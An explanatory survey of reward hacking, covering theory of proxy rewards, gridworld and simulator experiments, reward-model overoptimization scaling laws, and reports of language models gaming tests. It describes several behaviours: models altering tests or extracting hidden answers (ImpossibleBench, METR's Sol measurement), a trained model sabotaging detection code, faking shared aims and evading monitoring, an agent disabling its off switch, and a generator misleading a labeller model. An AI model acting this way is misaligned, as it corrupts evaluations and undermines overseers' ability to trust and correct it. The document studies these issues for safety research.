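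Unlike the collections of anecdotes, this experiment includes the cases in which nothing went wrong. But the 19.3% figure includes declines of any size and depends on how the researchers generated the rewards. People don't choose proxies by blending random numbers, so it is not an estimate of how often a human designer will have this problem. The other 80.7% of cases did not necessarily reach a high true return either.

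### Stopping at the bend

If the optimiser stopped at the fence, it would keep the whole gain in true return. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't see when it starts to fall, but may be able to put an upper limit θ on its angle to the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues turn such a limit into a stopping rule. At each step, divide the gain in proxy return by the distance that the policy's point moves, and stop before the first step where this is less than

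sin θ × the length of the proxy reward's vector.

The length leaves out any part of the reward that makes no difference between policies.

In the field, the proxy's vector has length 1. With a limit of 40 degrees, the threshold is sin 40°, or 0.64. Crossing the field gains 1 per metre, which is above the threshold, so the optimiser continues. Following the fence gains only 0.17, so it stops there. If the designer could be sure the angle was at most 5 degrees, the threshold would be 0.09 and the optimiser would continue along the fence. This would be safe, because every direction within 5 degrees of the proxy also points east of north, so moving east would raise the true return.

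The rule prevents a decline for every true reward within the limit, and it prevented every decline in the experiments. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule therefore suits tasks in which a decline would be very harmful and a mediocre result is acceptable.

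The guarantee fails if the angle is larger than the designer believes. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but reliable measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. Ratings of Sims's early creatures would have been a poor guide, because the tall towers had not evolved yet. The rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in a large environment. The theory also assumes that proxy gains diminish along the optimiser's path. If they don't, the rule merely stops at a worse point than necessary.

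### What the reward leaves out

A proxy often differs from the true reward by omitting something the designer values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several valuable attributes that all draw on limited resources. The proxy includes only some of these attributes, so the optimiser can trade away the rest.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer's true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and raises revenue and engagement quality together.

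| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and quality are scarce and easy to raise. Once all four attributes reach 5, each further gain in the proxy reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth.

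Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit, whichever attributes the designer includes. It requires that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the world impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

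Diminishing returns can produce this result. Suppose the first extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by half a unit, and each further unit reduces it by twice as much as the one before. Ten extra units of revenue then reduce well-being by 511.5 units. In the content example, well-being can't usefully fall below zero, so the harm is limited.

The model assumes that raising any attribute always takes resources from another. This is plausible for a system that already makes full use of its users' attention, but a badly designed system might improve everything at once. The theorem also concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, whereas real training stops. The theorem describes neglected side effects better than it describes Sims's creatures, because they could not walk at the start and so the optimiser had no walking ability to trade away.

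Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The optimiser could hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain, but it would then have to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the designer could regularly update the proxy to include the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the content example, these are revenue and quality. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable and the designer should switch the system off.

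Updating the proxy works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. It also requires the designer to know how much diversity and well-being matter at each stage. The designer may find this difficult, having left well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it matches the true objective in the behaviour they are used to seeing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this match in its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

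One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few automated cars among many human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed made the automated cars block the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block a ramp like this, so the failure did not show up in the correlation under the base policy.

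Laidlaw and colleagues object that Skalse's definition is too strict, because it accepts hardly any proxy except a rescaled version of the true reward. (Potential-based shaping provides some others.) Their own definition allows the rewards to disagree completely about behaviour that the base policy never produces. To limit the damage, they keep the new policy's visit counts close to those of the base policy. They measure the difference by the χ² divergence, which is the average of

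(new frequency / base frequency) − 1

over the states and actions that the new policy visits.

The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy far more heavily than the KL divergence does. Suppose the base policy does something once in a million steps and the new policy does it 10% of the time. The KL divergence is about 1.1, but the χ² divergence is about 10,000.

If P is the gain in proxy return and T the gain in true return, each measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, then

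T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

With r = 0.8, P = 1 and a divergence of 1.2, the true return improves by at least 0.43 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true return might have fallen. A designer who maximises the bound can avoid reward hacking, but may not improve the true return.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the traffic simulator and several other environments. In a simulated pandemic, the policy set the level of restrictions, and the proxy left out the political damage from some decisions. In a diabetes simulator, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true return over five runs, and higher numbers are better.

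| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in every task. Penalising changes in actions, as developers of language models usually do, helped in the traffic task but made almost no difference in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. Small changes in each insulin dose can add up to a dangerous glucose level, and a penalty on visits accounts for the states the patient reaches. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent. There, the χ² penalty scored 16.94, slightly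 better than the KL penalty's 16.81.

These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The designer could use the value from the theorem, but it depends on the correlation r, which the designer has to estimate. The experiments also used a neural network to approximate the χ² divergence, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

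The bound assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. If the base policy for Sims's task were the movement of ordinary animals, it would never include a tower, so the theorem would give no guarantee about towers. If the base policy were the random first generation, a creature that fell over might do no worse than the base policy, in which case falling over would not count as reward hacking under this definition.

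*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a very similar definition and proposes correcting the proxy with feedback instead of penalising the policy. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. This guarantee would be useful for traffic, where human driving is a reasonable reference, but much less useful for a task with no good reference policy.

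## Controlled experiments: how gaming changes with optimisation and capability

The theorems do not establish how often training finds policies with a high proxy return and a low true return, or whether more capable agents find them more often. Experimenters can study both questions by defining two scores: a proxy reward, which they use to train the agent, and a score representing the true objective, which they hide from it. They then vary one factor, such as the size of the agent's network, and record how each score changes.

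### Two scores on one board

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built nine games on boards of at most 10 × 10 squares. The agent moves one square at a time, typically losing 1 point per step and earning 50 for reaching a goal. Each game also has a hidden score, called the performance function, which differs from the reward in five of the games.

In one of these five, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that an agent that pushes the box straight down into a corner earns a reward of 45, while one that takes a detour and pushes it sideways earns 43. The agent can't get the box back out of the corner, so the performance function deducts 10 for leaving it there. The direct route therefore earns 2 more points of reward than the detour but scores 8 points lower on performance, with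 35 compared to 43.

Another game is a simplified CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction, and it can repeatedly step off the square and back on. Each pair of steps earns 3 points and loses 2, so 100 steps earn 50. Sailing the course properly earns the same reward, but the performance function counts only net progress round the track.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on each game for a million steps. In four of the five games, both algorithms achieved high reward but poor performance. In the fifth, the agent could press a button that disabled its off switch. One algorithm learned to press it and the other did not, as theory had predicted from how each one learns. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter even when the reward is the same.

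Leike and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it is unfair to judge agents by a score they never see, but reply that designers will often be in this position. An agent that is clumsy or easily confused loses reward, so training tends to correct the problem, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

### Varying the agent's capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger agents game more, which the gridworld experiments had not done. They used four simulators more realistic than the gridworlds, covering road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the road network.

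They mainly measured capability by the size of the policy network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
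| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. The researchers chose the nine proxies, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. In the Riverraid case with a penalty for shooting, agents with larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward. They flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the original game.

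Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in one simulator. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer, and the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then fell. The table lists this proxy, which gave smooth movement too little weight, as harmless, apparently because the table records the effect of network size. In the traffic simulator, they gave the agent more precise control by rounding each acceleration more finely. In the pandemic simulator, they increased the rate of random testing so that the agent had better information about infections.

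More precise control lowered the true reward, and better information lowered it slightly, but neither clearly raised the proxy reward. This looks more like drift among policies with similar proxy rewards than harder exploitation of the proxy. The pattern of stronger agents earning more proxy reward and less true reward better fits the results for network size and training time.

### The car that never merges

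The clearest abrupt change occurred in a traffic task much like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' later experiment, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Pan and colleagues found that smaller neural networks let the automated car merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped it on the on-ramp, blocking the cars behind it.

Suppose 20 cars are on a 1-kilometre stretch of motorway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds each, or 1,050 seconds in total. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds each, or 800 seconds in total. The proxy, average speed, rises from 20 to 23.8 metres per second, even counting the stationary car. But the average commute is longer once the car on the ramp has waited for more than 250 seconds. After ten minutes, the average is 67 seconds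 instead of 50.

The two scores diverge because a car's speed can't drop below zero, while its travel time has no upper limit. A stationary car therefore lowers the proxy score by a fixed amount, however long its passengers wait.

The change is probably abrupt because there is no good compromise between merging and blocking. A car that creeps forward and half-merges slows the motorway without getting anywhere itself, so a policy is unlikely to shift gradually from one to the other. Karwowski and colleagues' geometry suggests something similar, since the best policies lie at separate corners of a solid.

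An abrupt change is hard to foresee from smaller agents, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect it. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy of moderate quality and flagged policies that differed suspiciously. For each detector, the researchers measured the probability that it would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88.9%, but each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one task.

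### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studies language models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people to avoid the cost of human judgements. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

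They used two optimisers, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. They measured how far each optimiser moved the policy from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

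reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. In the formula for best-of-n, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks as the policy moves away. In the other formula, α and β play similar roles but have different values. That formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the start.

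The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, for best-of-n sampling.

| Answers compared | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2.5 here and corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Halving β would double the highest score and move the peak to d = 5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers, more than anyone would sample. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

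Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a kind of test that few claims about Goodhart's law have passed.

### What moved the peak and what did not

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant while β fell, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

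The size of the language model being optimised mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that larger policies gamed more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both policies could already write fluent answers. Pan's smallest networks may have been unable to represent the behaviour that exploited the proxy.

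A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have, but did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same effect, so a divergence limit that is safe for one optimiser may be too loose or too strict for another.

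Their formula suggests a benefit from collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose a developer splits a distance d into k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), which equals

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The extra term, βd ln k, is the gain from retraining. With β = 0.2, d = 10 and four stages, it is about 2.8. The gain can't grow for ever, because the formula fails when each stage becomes very short.

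### Later revisions to the curves

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they over-optimise too. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that quality rises and then falls therefore seems stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

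Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward can be at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

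where K is the limit on divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among answers.

The amount of data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number. With σ = 1 and p = 0.1, the gain is at most 3.9 with 10,000 comparisons and 5.4 with 10 million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by 38%.

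A developer following this rule would let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With 10,000 comparisons in the example, divergence beyond 7.6 can't raise the limit. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, even though the model assumes that each answer's quality is independent and a real reward model can learn from similar answers. The rule describes where improvement stops but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls if optimisation continues.

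### The hidden score is also a proxy

In all of these experiments, the "true" objective is a second measure that the researchers chose. The experiments can show that optimising the first measure lowers the second, but not that the second is what anyone wants.

Gao and colleagues give an example of this problem, in which the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy reward model, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 100 answers was about a tornado. The proxy scored it higher than the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34, so the experiment correctly recorded a decline. The best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55. A person would probably judge the pothole answer worse than the sponge, but the experiment recorded an improvement.

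Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people intend. Their curves may therefore understate the decline that people would notice.

The two insulin experiments treat different scores as the true objective. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true objective. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that put cost ahead of health, so spending more on insulin to protect the patient would count as a success in their experiment.

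Even a hidden score for a tiny game involves such choices. In the game with the box, an agent that stands still for all 100 steps does no damage but gets a performance score of −100, while an agent that jams the box in the corner gets 35. Leike and colleagues call their performance functions ad hoc and say that an agent designed around them would not count as progress.

### Language models on the same boards

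The agents in the gridworlds started with no knowledge of the task, whereas a language model can often guess what a game is about. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the games to four language models without further training. The prompts showed the board and the available moves but did not explain the goal, the reward or the dangers. The table gives the results for the boat race, which they shortened to 50 steps.

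| Model | Reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

GPT-5-mini ended one game by stepping back and forth between two squares, which Çağatan and Zhao present as reward hacking. But it did poorly in this game on both reward and the behaviour the designers intended. By the same arithmetic as before, 50 steps can earn a reward of at most about 25, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned the highest reward, close to that limit, by completing laps as intended.

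The game with a supervisor is also hard to interpret as gaming. A short cut crosses a square where the reward deducts 30 points only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the games. The hidden score always deducts the 30 points. An agent that exploited the reward would take the short cut only when the supervisor was absent, but all four models preferred it either way. GPT-5-mini's reward exceeded its hidden score by 14.7 points on average, close to the 15 expected from a model that always took the short cut.

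A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In the game with the off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it did not avoid being switched off. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the games. Training raised the reward but not the hidden score, which sometimes fell. Larger models had the same problem, although budget limits restricted the runs with the largest one. Çağatan and Zhao think this happens because a competent model quickly settles on a strategy that earns reward and never explores enough to discover the safe one. That could explain the boat race, where the two strategies earn the same reward, but it can't fully explain the short cut. When the supervisor is absent, the safe path earns less reward,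 so an agent that discovered it would have no reason to keep using it.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a true objective because it doesn't need a complete measure of good programming. It takes existing tasks, each with a written description and a set of tests, and alters the tests so that they contradict the description. In some tasks it changes the expected result of one test, and in others it adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The models are told that the description takes priority, so any program that passes the tests has violated it.

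The experiment covered eight models, most of them released in 2025. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly changed the tests, although the instructions forbade it, while others also wrote programs that behaved differently when tested.

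More capable models generally cheated more often on the software projects, which fits the pattern Pan and colleagues found. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. Greater capability makes more exploits available to a model, but the developer's training apparently affects how often the model uses them.

The instructions had a large effect. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's gaming rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. For OpenAI's o3, the same change reduced the rate from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so a model that passed had arguably followed half of an impossible request. But removing the request to pass the tests still left both models above 85%, so confusing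 instructions are not the main explanation.

Zhong and colleagues tested several other changes on the software projects with contradictory tests. When they let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance but stopped only the cheating that relied on changing them. Allowing several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

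The experiment compared how finished models behave under different conditions. It did not vary how much training each model had received, so its results don't show what in the training produced the cheating.

### What else a model learns when it games its training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave a language model information about ways to game programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be gamed in those ways. The model learned to game them, as expected. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests, such as by cooperating with malicious users and sometimes pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of gaming, it tried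 to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The researchers then changed the training prompt to present gaming as acceptable. The model still gamed nearly every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this method, called inoculation prompting, as a way to change what a model associates with the rewarded behaviour. If a model games a task it believes it should do honestly, training rewards it for breaking a rule, and it may learn to break rules in general. If the prompt permits gaming, the same behaviour is consistent with following instructions. This explanation is plausible, and the experiment supports it because the prompt changed while the gaming hardly did. Inoculation prompting limits a side effect of gaming but does not repair the faulty reward.

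*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to game their training tasks, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models whose prompts presented gaming as acceptable scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never gamed. The study also tried to prevent misalignment without a prompt, by first training a model on invented documents saying that gaming is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief far more often, even when challenged in a debate, but it still became misaligned. A model's stated view of gaming therefore does not reliably predict what it will learn from gaming.

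*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a much larger model that Anthropic trained in 2026 on 80 of its own training environments, which the company knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests with no obvious grader. Anthropic concludes that the model seeks reward within the current task. This fault is narrower than the general misbehaviour in the 2025 study, but harder to detect because a test with no visible grader would miss it.

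## Observation of language models that game their tests

Researchers designed most of the experiments above to provoke gaming, so the results don't show how often released models do it. Evidence about those models comes partly from outside evaluators, who often find gaming while trying to measure something else, and partly from the developers' own tests.

### The warnings of 2025

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that recent models were gaming its tests. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an outsider's account of trying to repeat the work, METR found unusually high rates of gaming on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and OpenAI's o3 stood out. In the task that was easiest to game, the model had to speed up a script that fine-tunes another model, without changing the resulting model. The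 score depended on running time, so the model could improve it either by making the script more efficient or by skipping part of the work.

METR also changed the instructions to see whether the gaming would stop. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reproduces the rates of gaming.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
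| A request to keep to the intended methods | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to avoid shortcuts because the script will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The table does not give the number of attempts. If METR made 20 with each prompt, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two attempts, which could easily be chance. The figures are therefore weak evidence that one prompt works better than another, but good evidence that none of the prompts came close to stopping the behaviour. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench worked far better on GPT-5, but it also gave the model something else to do.

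METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the models knew users did not intend this behaviour and did it anyway. The prompts partly support that conclusion. A model told "please do not cheat" has been informed that the user objects to cheating, but it may not classify its own method as cheating.

An independent comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, tested five models in four scenarios, one of them adapted from RE-Bench. It also found that o3 gamed the tests by far the most, often after being told not to. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the results. One of the five models tested was the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or an earlier one, so its fairly low rate of gaming calls for some caution.

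### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that would take a person two hours, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

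In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it raises the score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

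The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is about five and a half years.

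To see how the same attempts can produce such different answers, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths.

| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |

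If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls below 50% between tasks of 4 hours and tasks of 16 hours. A straight line between those two points, with task length on a log scale, puts the horizon at about 10 hours. Under the other two rules, the rate is still above 50% at 16 hours, the length of the longest task, so any figure for the horizon is an extrapolation.

None of the three rules can establish whether the model could have solved those four long tasks honestly. Its real success rate at 16 hours is 40% if it could have solved none of them and 80% if it could have solved all of them. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Discarding also leaves fewer results for the long tasks, which determine the horizon. METR had no data left for several of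 them.

METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Because of the gaming, it depended more on OpenAI, the developer, for evidence. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Solutions that pass and solutions that count

The same problem affects other measurements of programming ability. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. Rogero reports that the reviewer judged 63% of the successful attempts to have retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If Claude had solved 70% of the tasks, it would have worked out solutions to only about 26% of all the tasks. This figure could underestimate its ability, because Claude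 might also have been able to derive the answers it looked up.

Whether looking up a solution is a failure depends on whose objective counts. A customer with a broken program may be happy that the model found an existing fix. But the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could fix a program that nobody had fixed before, and retrieved answers don't show that.

Gaming seems to be especially common on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating among apparently successful attempts at such tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the study behind it, puts the share at 16% or more for tasks of at least eight hours. A measured success rate of 50% would then be at most 42% without cheating. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task about 80% of the time on an early version of MirrorCode, where a model has to recreate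 a program without seeing its source code.

Even if models never cheated, passing a test would not always mean doing the work. In 2025, METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks and had people review the results. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed the manual review. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agent exploited the tests. The tests did not cover everything that a reviewer looks for, so code could pass them legitimately and still fall short of the true objective.

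### When one language model scores another

Developers increasingly use language models to score other systems, which gives an optimiser something new to exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe several cases that researchers found while working on something else.

One case involved ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles. It classified each puzzle by ten skills, such as searching a tree, and tried to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. Ten skills, each either needed or not, give 1,024 combinations. One language model, the generator, wrote a puzzle for a requested set of skills. A second, the labeller, then read the code and judged which skills the puzzle required.

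In a run that began with only three puzzles, the generator started to put a comment above its code claiming that the puzzle needed several advanced skills. The code was simple and used none of them. The labeller repeated the claims, so the archive filled up with puzzles that appeared varied. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labeller only the code.

Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but a less dramatic explanation is also possible. The system had prompted the model for a puzzle involving certain skills, and a language model is likely to reply with a comment naming those skills, whether or not the code matches the comment. The labeller's mistake would then have been enough to get the puzzle into the archive, without any plan to deceive the labeller.

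In an older case at OpenAI, Paul Christiano's team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The trained model steered every story it received towards a wedding party. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

Dharna and colleagues think that the people who supplied the original judgements probably favoured wedding stories. Christiano suggested instead that a weak reward model gave weddings a higher chance of being positive than other happy events. It might, for example, give a wedding a 99% chance and a reunion only 90%, because people describe reunions in more varied ways. A reader might like both endings equally, but training would favour the wedding every time. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of decline, but here it went far enough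 for anyone to notice.

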